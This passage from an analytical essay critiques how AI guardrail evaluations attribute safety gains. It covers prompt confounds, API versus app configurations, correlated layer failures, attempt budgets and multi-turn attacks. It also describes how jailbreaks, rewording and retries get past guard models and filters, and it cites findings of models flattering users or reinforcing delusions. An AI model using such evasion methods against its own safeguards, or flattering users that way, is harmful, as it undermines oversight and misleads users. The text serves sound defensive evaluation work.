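DeepSeek starts 9.5 points behind Opus. The guardrail adds 7.7 points and the instructions add 5.5. With the guardrail alone, DeepSeek would reach 71.9%, still below Opus, so it needs the instructions as well to score higher. A developer who measured only plain DeepSeek and DeepSeek with both additions would attribute 13.2 points to the guardrail instead of 7.7.

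The size of that error depends on the model. By the same calculation, it would be 5.5 points for DeepSeek and 0.4 for Opus. For GPT-5.2 Pro, the error would instead make the guardrail look 0.3 points worse than it is. Readers therefore can't apply a standard correction to published figures.

Giving Opus the same instructions doesn't isolate the guardrail's effect. Opus would rise only to 74.1%, leaving DeepSeek 3.3 points ahead, and the instructions would still account for a large part of that lead. In the HarmBench case, by contrast, a safety reminder on Llama was enough to erase guarded Qwen's lead. To measure the guardrail's own effect, the developer has to run DeepSeek with the instructions but without the guardrail.

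The assumption that the gains add up may also be wrong. If the instructions and the guardrail prevent the same mistakes, DeepSeek with both might do no better than DeepSeek with the guardrail alone. The guardrail would then add only 2.2 points to an agent that already had the instructions. Naik and colleagues call the guardrail's gains "complementary", but they would need to test both interventions together to show this.

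Two safety prompts can work against each other. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) describes an experiment that tested all four combinations of a neutral or security-focused system prompt with a neutral or security-focused user prompt. It measured recall, the share of true cases that a detector catches. With a neutral system prompt, the security-focused user prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's recall from 52.8% to 67.4%. With a security-focused system prompt, it lowered recall from 98.5% to 85.7%. Because these opposite effects nearly cancel, the user prompt's average effect was only +0.9 points.

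### Prompts and actual attack rates

Because GuardianAgentBench mainly measures task performance, its results may not carry over to attacks. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) measured how a safety prompt changed attack success rates on 13 models, and the effect depended on the attack. The prompt reduced success by 21.5% for attempts to make the agent run malicious code. It increased success by 9.4% for "function overlapping", which the benchmark classes among attacks that exploit mismatched meanings rather than openly malicious requests. Nine models became more vulnerable to that attack and two became less vulnerable. The benchmark covers 20 attack types, so one or two of the weaker results could be due to chance. Even so, a developer could make the same safety prompt look helpful or harmful by choosing which attacks to test.

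The comparator's ordinary prompt can also make it more vulnerable. *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026) tests agents that work with websites, documents, phones and video, and some of its attacks imitate on-screen system messages. Some of the benchmark's usual prompts tell the agent to handle such messages by itself. When the evaluators removed instructions to trust official-looking messages and told agents to treat what they saw as evidence rather than orders, average attack success fell from 55.2% to 50.6%. If the guarded model had the revised prompt and the comparator had the usual one, the guarded model would have an advantage that didn't come from its guardrail.

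### Varying the prompt and the filter together

An evaluator can separate the prompt's effect from the filter's by testing every combination of the two. Abdulkadir (2025) did this on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*. He combined four short safety instructions, each on or off, with three settings for a filter that replaces harmful answers with a refusal, giving 16 × 3 = 48 configurations. His aim was to find good configurations automatically, but the appendix lists results for nearly all of them, so readers can compare the separate effects.

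Four of the configurations show how this works. The figures are success rates for 50 requests for malicious code.

| | No filter | Mild filter |
|---|---|---|
| No safety instructions | 48% | 44% |
| All four instructions | 50% | 40% |

Between the first and last cells, the filter and instructions together cut attack success by 8 points, or 17%. The filter's share of that drop depends on which is added first. If the filter is added first, it cuts attack success by 4 points and the instructions cut it by another 4. If the instructions are added first, they raise attack success by 2 points and the filter then cuts it by 10. Averaged over the two orders, the filter accounts for 7 points of the reduction and the instructions for 1 (all calculated).

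With 50 requests, though, each one is worth 2 points, so these differences are tiny. The full set of configurations is more informative because it tests the filter under 16 different prompts. On average, the mild filter lowered the rate from 49.9% to 43.5%. The rate fell under 13 prompts and didn't change under the other 3 (calculated). The configurations all use the same 50 requests, so they aren't 16 independent tests, but the filter's effect clearly doesn't depend on one favorable prompt.

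With the mild filter, adding instructions made no difference on average to the share of responses the classifier flagged as harmful. It flagged 22% with no instructions and an average of about 23% (calculated) across the 15 prompts that contained instructions. Abdulkadir writes that prompts and filtering together do better on harmless requests than filtering alone, but the example given, all four instructions with the mild filter, also had 22% flagged.

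The attack success rates are hard to trust because the same classifier both filters and judges the answers. The mild filter replaces any answer the classifier rates at least 50% likely to be harmful, so if the judge uses the same threshold, none of the original answers that get through should count as harmful. Yet 44% of the malware requests and 90% of the jailbreaks still counted as successes with only the filter on. The classifier's input includes the user's request as well as the answer, so it may be marking exchanges as harmful even when the answer is a refusal. If so, the filter stopped far more attacks than the results show. Abdulkadir acknowledges that sharing the classifier is a source of bias. The design is worth copying, but with a separate judge and more prompts.

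### The same model in the app and through the API

The comparator's prompt also depends on how the evaluator accesses the model. AI companies offer their models in consumer apps and through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model. Most evaluators use the API because it is easier to automate. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's apps start every conversation with a system prompt, and updates to it don't apply to the API. Anthropic publishes one version of this prompt, but some chats use unpublished versions.

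The prompt can matter a great deal. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 5 gives results for the same models through the API with no system prompt and on Claude.ai. The figures below show the share of long conversations about suicide and self-harm that each model handled appropriately.

| Model | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
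| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |

A guarded product that handled 10% of these conversations badly would have 76% fewer failures than Fable 5 through the API, where Fable 5 failed 42% of the time, but two and a half times as many as Fable 5 on Claude.ai (calculated). Sonnet 4.6 ranks first of the four models through the API and last on Claude.ai, although the margins of error are wide enough that its API lead could be chance.

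The app's prompt doesn't always help. In long conversations about child safety, Sonnet 5 improved from 88% to 96% on Claude.ai, but Sonnet 4.6 fell from 92% to 85%. The difference was much smaller for single requests about self-harm, where Sonnet 5 scored 98.8% through the API and 99.8% on Claude.ai.

Independent studies have also found that the gap varies by model, although most measured something other than resistance to attacks. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held long conversations with ChatGPT in which a simulated user expressed delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the other direction. The size of these gaps is uncertain because there were only 14 conversations for each model and access route.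 Kirgis and colleagues also found that one API model's behaviour reversed within two months, so the date of a test matters too.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) used a much larger sample of 57,000 responses to measure how readily four models flatter or side with the user. The models were generally more sycophantic in the app than through the API. But DeepSeek sided with both parties to the same dispute, depending on which one was asking, 43% of the time in the app and 82.3% through the API.

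Copying the app's system prompt into the API may not reproduce the app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann et al., 2026) compared seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems on nine benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. Scores were 3.4 points higher through the API on average, but the direction of the gap varied by system and benchmark. For the five systems whose app prompts had circulated publicly, adding those prompts to the API only reduced the average size of the gap from 6.5 points to 6.4. The copied prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the apps may have used slightly different models or had other components that an outside evaluator can't control, such as the provider's own filters.

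Evidence about refusals is weaker. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali et al., 2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT and concluded that the web apps moderate their answers more than the APIs do. With GPT-4o as the judge, Gemini's app was more restrictive for 18 statements and its API for 9, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12, calculated). Human annotators found an even smaller difference, 6 against 4. Another judge, Claude Haiku, found large differences for both systems, but it agreed with the humans on ChatGPT only 14% of the time. It isn't safe to assume that the app is always stricter.

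### Identical prompts or recommended configurations

An evaluator can give every system the same prompt or run each one as its provider recommends. Both methods can be fair, but they support different claims.

When every model gets the same prompt, the results can show, for example, that one model makes fewer mistakes than another given the same job and instructions. This is useful to a company that is building its own agent and will write the prompt whichever model it buys. The main GuardianAgentBench results allow this comparison because every agent had the same system prompt and tools, and the models ran through official APIs with default settings.

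The same prompt can help one model much more than another, as the instructions did for DeepSeek. A developer who refined the prompt on its own base model has tuned it for only one side of the comparison. Using someone else's prompt or reporting results for several prompts would help. An empty prompt would also be the same for every model, but it may be a poor guide to real use. Anthropic, for example, encourages developers of services where users could be in distress to add safety language like that in its own app.

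Testing systems in their recommended configurations supports a claim about products, and most people will read a headline comparison with a frontier model as that kind of claim. But there may be more than one recommended configuration. If the guarded product is a public chatbot, the natural comparison is with the other company's app. A component for software developers should be compared with the API, using the prompt a competent developer would write after reading the provider's advice. In both cases, the evaluator should report the access route, the prompt if known, and the date.

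## Crediting a layer when the model would have refused anyway

*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) tests AgentWarden, a governance layer for AI agents, and reports an attack success rate of 0% on every model. One part of the layer tells the agent about only the tools its task needs. Another part, the Safety Router, inspects each tool call after the model makes it and removes dangerous calls before they run.

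In their largest set of direct attacks, Sidik and Rokach gave 100 adversarial tasks to an agent running on DeepSeek. The model refused 54, the router blocked 38, and the other 8 produced no dangerous tool call. The router didn't contribute to the 54 refusals, because it had nothing to block. Sidik and Rokach accurately attribute the combined 92 to the model and the infrastructure together. Crediting the router with all 92 would overstate its contribution by a factor of about 2.4 (calculated).

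The 38 is a fairly good measure of what the router did, because each block removed a call the model had actually made. It is probably still an upper limit on the harm prevented, since the router always blocks certain tools, including the one that runs shell commands, whatever the command is. Over the full batch, which also had 400 harmless tasks, the router blocked 117 calls, about 22 of which were ordinary file writes.

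Sidik and Rokach also show how two models handled four example attacks. Qwen2.5-7B attempted the dangerous action every time, and the router blocked all four calls. DeepSeek refused three itself, so the router blocked only one. Both models end up at 0% with the router, but without it four dangerous calls would have gone ahead on Qwen and one on DeepSeek. Four examples are too few for a reliable rate, but a test with eight attacks per model gave similar results. The router blocked five on Gemma 4 and one on DeepSeek, and the models refused the rest.

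The 0% counts only tool calls. In one live test, Qwen answered a request for a remote shell with written instructions instead of a tool call, and the router didn't block the instructions because it doesn't check ordinary text.

Sidik and Rokach conclude that safety training and the layer are "additive, not redundant". Their counts can't show this, because the router checks only the calls that the model makes. No attack can be counted as both refused by the model and blocked by the router, however redundant the two protections are. To measure the overlap, they would have to test whether the router would also have blocked the calls that DeepSeek refused to make.

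Sidik and Rokach compared the system with and without the layer on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the emails, files and other data that tools return. DeepSeek's attack success rate fell from 90.3% to 88.9% over 949 cases. That 1.4-point drop is within the margin of error, which is about 2.7 points if the two runs are treated as independent (calculated). They expected a small effect, because these attacks arrive in tool outputs and AgentWarden checks the agent's requests to tools. The same model and layer can therefore have an attack success rate of 0% on attacks that the model refuses or the router recognises, and 88.9% on attacks like these.

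### Ninety-eight blocks and seven prevented successes

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed report both how often a safeguard blocks and how often attacks succeed without it. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b, two open models from 2023. Five can block a prompt: a guard model trained to recognise harmful text, two probes that read the target model's internal activations, and two filters that look for unnatural text. The other two change how the model answers. One is a system prompt that encourages refusal, and the other has the model answer several scrambled copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote.

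The guard model's results on Vicuna show how little a block rate can reveal. The last column is calculated.

| Attack | Guard's block rate | ASR without guard | ASR with guard | Successes prevented per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 98% | 7% | 0% | 7 |
| Request with a fixed adversarial suffix | 98% | 32% | 0% | 32 |
| Prompt found by automated search | 96% | 74% | 3% | 71 |

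The guard blocked 98 of 100 plain requests, but Vicuna complied with only 7 when it had no guard, so at least 91 of the blocked requests would have failed anyway. A developer who compared the 98% with a frontier model's refusal rate would be crediting the guard with a result that an old 7-billion-parameter model nearly achieves alone. Against the automated search, the guard blocked slightly fewer prompts, but ten times as many of those it blocked would have succeeded without it.

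The block rate can't even rank safeguards. The two probes blocked 89% and 21% of the plain requests, and the system prompt blocked none, yet all three lowered attack success from 7% to 3%. With only seven successes to prevent, this test couldn't distinguish good safeguards from mediocre ones, though the block rates alone would suggest that it had.

A more demanding test on Llama-2 used 800 prompts that the automated search had generated to attack the various safeguards and the unguarded model. One probe blocked 514 of them, but its results had a correlation of 0.965 with the unguarded model's, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed without it. A filter for unnatural text blocked only 295 but changed many more outcomes, so its correlation with the unguarded model was 0.520.

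The same number of blocks can also prevent very different amounts of harm on different models. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) put guards in front of InternVL3 and Pixtral, two open models that accept images as well as text. One guard, WildGuard, blocked all 100 plainly worded harmful requests to each model. This cut the attack success rate from 45% to 0% on Pixtral but only from 5% to 0% on InternVL3, which had refused nearly all the requests without a guard. Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 of the requests to each model, which cut Pixtral's rate from 45% to 9% but left InternVL3's at 5%.

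### When the model and the layer miss the same attacks

The usual argument for adding layers is that one will catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains this with the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each layer is a slice and harm gets through only where the holes in every slice line up. The benefit of a new layer therefore depends on which harms it misses as well as how many.

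Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact formula for two layers that face the same input. If an attack gets past them with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two failures, then the attack gets past both with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

A model's built-in refusal can serve as one of the two layers, provided the guardrail only blocks and doesn't change what the model reads. Suppose the model complies with 20% of attacks and the guardrail misses 10%. The formula gives

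$$0.2\times0.1+\rho\sqrt{0.2\times0.8\times0.1\times0.9}=0.02+0.12\rho$$

If the failures are independent ($\rho = 0$), 2% of attacks succeed and the layer effect is 18 points. If $\rho$ is 0.5, 8% succeed and the layer effect is 12 points. The guardrail blocks 90% of attacks in both cases. At the highest possible correlation, about 0.67, the model complies with every attack that the guardrail misses, and the layer effect is 10 points.

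In Zhang and colleagues' tests of Llama Guard, 45% of requests succeeded on Pixtral without the guard, and the guard missed 19%. If the guard's misses were independent of the model's refusals, 8.6% of requests would succeed with the guard in place, close to the measured 9%. On InternVL3, the same assumption predicts about 1%, but the measured rate was 5% (both predictions are calculated). Perhaps the few requests that InternVL3 answered were borderline ones that the guard also accepted, though five successes are too few to be sure.

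Overlap of this kind is common between language models that do the same job. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of fixed rules and four language-model judges on 560 dangerous agent actions, such as deleting a production database. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43 (calculated). The rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

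Yang converts such results into an effective number of layers, which is the number of independent layers with the same average miss rate that would let through as much. It equals the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the layers' geometric-mean miss rate. This gives about 1.3 layers for the two judges (ln 0.052 / ln 0.105) and about 2.1 for the rules and the judge (both calculated).

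A guardrail can therefore perform better when tested alone without improving the system. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's miss rate fell by 20%, from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through. By contrast, a crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions when used alone, caught two or three of the actions that each combination had missed.

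These correlations come from fixed test cases, and nobody rewrote the actions to get past the rules. Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% on a set of cases from a less familiar domain. It is also unclear why the judges fail together. The general difficulty of the cases explains 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the method.

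### The layer that acts first gets the credit

The example with a correlation of 0.5 sorts 100 attacks as follows.

| | Guardrail would block | Guardrail would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model would refuse | 78 | 2 |
| Model would comply | 12 | 8 |

If the guardrail screens prompts before they reach the model, the log will show 90 guardrail blocks. If it checks the model's output afterwards, the log will show 12. The same 8 attacks succeed either way, and the layer effect is 12 points in both arrangements, so only the second log measures it correctly. But the second log overstates the model's effect, because it shows 80 refusals when all but 2 of those attacks would have failed without them.

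Hossain and colleagues studied gates that compare text with known attack phrases, and their results are an almost pure case of this. They recorded what stopped each of 90 attacks hidden in tool results or stored memory, and credited a gate whenever it had blocked anything in the run. Llama-3.1-8B resisted all 90 attacks without the gates. When the gates were on, the researchers credited them with stopping all 90. No attack succeeded in either condition, so the layer effect was zero.

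On Qwen3-4B, the gates again got credit for stopping 90 attacks, but only 6 of those had succeeded without them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all 90 without the gates, yet the gates still got credit for stopping 36 when they were added.

Hossain and colleagues call this change "mechanism substitution" and see it as beneficial because protection that comes from a model may disappear when a developer switches models, whereas the developer controls the gates. That is a reasonable argument for a redundant layer, but the layer's value depends on what happens when a model would have complied, so the evidence has to come from such a model. The 90 blocks on Llama show that the gates recognise these attacks, but the six attacks they stopped on Qwen that would otherwise have succeeded are better evidence that the gates help.

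A layer that acts late can have the reverse problem and look nearly useless. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence with an input detector and an output detector. Many test prompts never reached the output detector, so the evaluators tested it separately on prompts that had passed the input check and produced unsafe answers. This is a sensible way to find out whether the detector works, but the resulting detection rate doesn't measure its contribution to the whole system, which also depends on how often such prompts occur.

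A customer who already has the model and is deciding whether to add the guardrail needs to know how many attacks only the guardrail stops, which is 12. Averaging over the possible orders, as with the prompt and filter on Mistral earlier, would split the 78 shared attacks evenly and credit the guardrail with 51. That might be a fair way to divide credit between two teams.

### Recovering what would have happened

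An evaluator can correct the credit given to a layer by finding out what the system would have done without the block. For an output check, the evaluator can score the suppressed answers, as Bayoumi and colleagues did, and count those judged harmful as successes the check prevented.

For a gate on tool calls, the evaluator has to save each call and its arguments before the gate removes it, so that a judge can decide whether the call was dangerous. The evaluator can also run the call against simulated tools to learn whether it would have achieved anything. Sidik and Rokach found that their original test script recorded only the calls left after the gate acted. A blocked call appeared as an empty list, just like a refusal by the model, and only the block message in the response distinguished the two. A newer version of the script records which stage acted.

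An input filter takes more work to evaluate, because a blocked prompt never reaches the model. The evaluator has to send the prompt to the unguarded model as well and score the answer without releasing it. This loses the computation saved by blocking early, which can be large. Hossain and colleagues found that their gates made runs with prompt-injection attacks about three to four times faster on the open models. But the extra runs are needed only during testing, and a random sample of the blocked prompts would be enough to estimate the rate.

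Alotaibi and Ahmed did this for every safeguard by also sending all the test prompts to the bare model. On Vicuna, the guard blocked 786 of 800 prompts written by the automated search. Attacks succeeded 73.5% of the time without the guard and 1.4% with it, so it prevented about 577 successful attacks (calculated). Roughly three-quarters of its blocks therefore stopped an attack that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with about 7% on the plain requests.

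The comparison also showed that two safeguards did nothing. They blocked none of the 800 prompts and returned Vicuna's own answer every time. Their failures had a correlation of 1.0 with each other, which could have looked like a shared weakness, but they also had a correlation of 1.0 with the unguarded model's failures. This case is reason enough to follow Alotaibi and Ahmed's recommendation to always include the unguarded model in such comparisons.

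Zhang and colleagues use a method that needs no new model runs. A guard returns a fixed message when it blocks a prompt, so an exact text match separates its blocks from refusals the model wrote. They tested InternVL3 on 100 harmful requests rendered as images. The combined system refused 91 with Llama Guard, which reads only text, and all 100 with a guard that also reads images. Both totals are high, but the second guard blocked 99 of the requests while Llama Guard blocked none, so the model wrote all 91 of the refusals in the Llama Guard run.

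This method measures each layer's share of the refusals, not how much harm the layer prevented. The guard that reads images produced 99% of the refusals on InternVL3 but lowered the attack success rate only from 8% to 0%. On Pixtral, which complied far more often without a guard, the same guard lowered the rate from 60% to 2%. Zhang and colleagues account for this by reporting unguarded rates alongside the shares.

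They also found that an evaluator can inflate the share of refusals credited to a guard by giving it the wrong text. When they disguised harmful requests as code or formal logic, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of 100 and accounted for 41 to 45% of the refusals. When they gave it the original request behind the disguise, which no guard would see in real use, it blocked 98 and accounted for 99%. For requests disguised as code on InternVL3, the apparent layer effect rose from 9 points to 56. They audited other teams' test code and found that this mistake would be easy to make, but they found no published result inflated by it.

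Logging also has limits. A layer that rewrites the prompt leaves no suppressed output to inspect, so the evaluator needs a separate run without the layer. In a long agent task, a block changes everything that follows, and the evaluator can't tell from one saved call how the rest of the task would have gone. A layer can also weaken the model's own refusals. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) describes attacks hidden in the descriptions of an agent's tools. Filters based on Llama Guard lowered attack success by 15.3% on GPT-4o but raised it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because the guardrail's instructions interfered with Gemini's safety training. Counting blocks would not reveal this increase, because the count can't be negative.

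### Separate tests and the assembled system

Developers often test each layer separately and then combine the results on paper. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions that this can confuse:

- Can an attacker who writes a new prompt for each safeguard reach the same harmful goals past both of them?
- Does a single prompt get past both?
- How often does an attacker beat the complete system, with every safeguard running?

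Two safeguards can fail on the same goal without failing on the same prompt. An attacker might get past a filter for unnatural text with a fluent prompt, and past a guard model with one that sounds innocent, but each safeguard might have caught the prompt that beat the other. The formula for two layers concerns failures on a single prompt, so it can't use failure rates from attacks tailored to each safeguard. Customers mostly care about how the complete system performs.

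Even the correlation between safeguards has to be compared with a baseline. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard on Vicuna separately, the correlations between pairs that didn't include the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But two runs of the same attack against unguarded Vicuna had an average correlation of 0.62. Much of the apparent overlap is probably because some harmful goals are easier to reach than others, whatever safeguards are in place.

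They then compared the calculated estimate with a real attack on six of the safeguards together, leaving out the guard model because it dominated the results. In separate tests, all six safeguards had failed on the same 47% of attempts, which suggested that 47% would get past the combined system. The measured rate was 57%. The best single safeguard let through 65%, so adding the other five lowered the rate by about 7 points instead of the expected 17. None of the four pairs they assembled did better than its stronger member alone.

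The estimate of false refusals was further off. Vicuna alone refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts, and 60 were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when each was tested separately. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to the two safeguards that change how the model answers. The system prompt makes the model more reluctant to answer, and the other safeguard then shows it scrambled copies of the question. On a larger set of harmless prompts, the estimate was 90%, and the assembled system refused 398 of 400 (99.5%).

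The attacker's method matters as much as the combination of layers. The guard model lowered Vicuna's attack success rate from 74% to 3% against the automated search. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test with a language model that reads the target's reply and rewrites its own prompt. This attacker tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per goal, compared with 720 for the search, and so did much worse against most of the safeguards. But it succeeded 19% of the time against the guard. The search had combined stock sentences that the guard flagged as a jailbreak, whereas the language model reworded the request until it seemed harmless.

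With the guard in place, 81% of the second attacker's attempts failed, compared with 78% against Vicuna with no guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite the 81% as evidence that the guard is still useful, but the 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 6.5 points if the two sets of attempts are treated as independent (calculated). The comparison may slightly understate the guard's effect, since their searches against a safeguard start from prompts already refined against the bare model. Even so, most of the 81% is due to Vicuna itself. The guard prevented about 3 successes per 100 attempts by this attacker, compared with 71 per 100 by the other.

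## One attempt, many attempts and the choice of prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed report how many prompts each of their attackers tried, so readers can account for differences in that number. Many comparisons between a guarded product and a frontier model omit the number of attempts made against each system.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. To define that probability, an evaluator must specify which goals the attackers pursue, what counts as success and what the attackers may do, including how many times they can try. If two tests differ on these points, their rates may estimate probabilities that don't make sense to compare. The hypothetical drug trial would have the same problem if it compared three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one, and enrolling more patients wouldn't fix it.

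### 392 answers against one

A 2023 study tested two methods for attacking Llama 2 13B, which had attack success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. For the first method, the researchers sampled 392 answers per goal and in effect counted the goal as reached if any of them was harmful. For the second, they sampled one answer per goal.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, an attacker fails K times in a row with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself K times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

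$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If the success rate p is 1% per attempt and K is 392 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 98%. A method that rarely works on any single attempt can therefore score far higher than one that works a third of the time but is tried only once.

The formula has the same consequence for defences. If two identical systems each give way to 5% of attempts, and the evaluator makes one attempt per goal on the first and ten on the second, their measured rates are 5% and 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The first system then appears to allow 87.5% fewer successful attacks, although the systems are the same (calculated).

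According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, hidden instructions got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on a single attempt and in 33.6% within ten attempts. The model is the same in both cases, but the single-attempt rate is 86% lower.

However, the formula is only a rough guide. This table compares its predictions with measured rates for prompt injection. The measured rates for the other three models come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.

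| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The predictions are all too high, probably because some goals are much harder to reach than others. Suppose attacks on one system succeed 5% of the time on every goal, while attacks on another always succeed on five goals in a hundred and never on the rest. Both systems score 5% on one attempt. With ten attempts per goal, the first scores 40% and the second still scores 5%. An evaluator therefore can't calculate a ten-attempt rate from a one-attempt rate and has to run the ten attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models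 under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) similarly notes that two attackers with nearly equal one-attempt rates can need very different numbers of attempts to reach the same success rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues resampled answers from Llama 2. Under most sampling settings, about 20% of single answers were harmful. But the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer among 49 rose considerably as the settings became more random, because many prompts went from almost no chance of a harmful answer to a small one. A prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful answer on each attempt has a 39% chance of producing at least one in 49 attempts (calculated).

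They also used resampling to check an earlier evaluation of 17 attack methods, which had given each method about 50 tries but unaltered requests only one. On Llama 2 7B, the unaltered requests scored 0.31 with one try and 0.83 with 50, close to the best attack's 0.88 and well above most of the others. Some of the rise may be judge error, because the two studies used different judges and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that repeated sampling can benefit from a judge's mistakes. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the 0.83 isn't evidence about current models, but it does show how much of an attack's apparent strength can come from the number of tries.

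Giving both systems the same number of attempts removes the artificial improvement, but the result then holds only for that number. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared attack methods on one model and found that one method succeeded more often than another after five calls (60.5% against 43.5%) but less often after a hundred (91.5% against 96.0%). The ranking of two defences can presumably reverse in the same way. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that evaluators choose several attempt limits before testing and report the results for each, so that a developer cannot pick the most flattering one afterwards.

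The kind of retry also affects the result. A filter made of fixed rules treats the same prompt the same way every time, but a model's built-in refusal can vary from one answer to the next. A test that only repeats each prompt word for word will therefore favour a product that relies on such a filter. Letting the attacker reword the prompts would be fairer.

### Counting attempts or counting goals

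Even with equal budgets, evaluators can count the same runs in two ways. In a test described in Anthropic's card, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With extended thinking on, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%).

The choice also changes the relative reduction. For the older Opus 4.8, 7.03% of attempts succeeded and 23 scenarios were vulnerable. Opus 5 therefore had 92% fewer successful attempts but only 43% fewer vulnerable scenarios (calculated). The first figure is more relevant to a company worried about its agent encountering a planted instruction once, and the second to a company facing a persistent attacker.

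When a guardrail layer has a small effect, whether it appears to help or hurt can depend on whether the report counts successful attempts or vulnerable scenarios. Anthropic repeated the test with an added safeguard that inspects the results of tool calls. On Claude Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of vulnerable scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, but a developer could make the safeguard look effective by reporting only the first.

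### Single prompts and conversations

An attacker can also keep trying within one conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models on 2,006 single prompts each and on a separate set of multi-turn attacks.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
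| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% (calculated) | 7.89% |

A product built on Nova 2 Lite with a guardrail layer that does nothing would have about 12 times as many successful attacks as GPT-5.4 in the single-turn test, but 68% fewer in the multi-turn test (both figures are calculated). The entire 68% reduction comes from the difference between the base models. It is too large to be chance, even if all the attacks in one conversation count as a single observation.

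Conley and Chang attribute the shifts to iterative pressure, which is plausible for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. But extra turns only give an attacker more opportunities, so they alone can't explain why Nova 2 Lite's rate fell by 26 points. The single prompts and the conversations must also have differed in their requests or in how those requests were phrased. This makes the report weaker evidence about the effect of conversation, though it still shows that a ranking from one test may not hold in another.

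Cisco sells guardrails, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that every frontier model has weaknesses. Conley and Chang acknowledge that they chose many of the prompts because those prompts tend to succeed, and that they tested the models without the system prompts and filters a finished product might have. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Cisco's interest matters less for the comparison between models, since it is hard to see how the company would gain from Nova 2 Lite doing well.

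### Figures copied from other tests

A developer who tests only its own product and copies the comparator's rate from a paper or leaderboard can easily compare rates that allowed different numbers of attempts without noticing. For example, it may test each goal once and copy a rate that allowed ten attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code, so even a careful developer may be unable to check how many attempts a rate allowed.

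Evaluations can also differ in their choice of prompts. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) found evaluations that cut their datasets to as few as 40 prompts, often with little explanation of how the researchers chose them.

Beyer and colleagues also attacked Llama-3.1-8B with one method under several reasonable set-ups, varying details such as the conversation template and the numerical precision of the model's weights. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, but was 47% when they left out the system message. A developer who measured 47% and copied 85% as the baseline could report a 45% relative reduction in the success rate between two copies of the same model (calculated).

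A model's name may not identify the system either. Conley and Chang list Grok 4.1 Fast twice, with a multi-turn rate of 88.30% with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of security research on language models, found that 73.6% of papers left the exact model version ambiguous.

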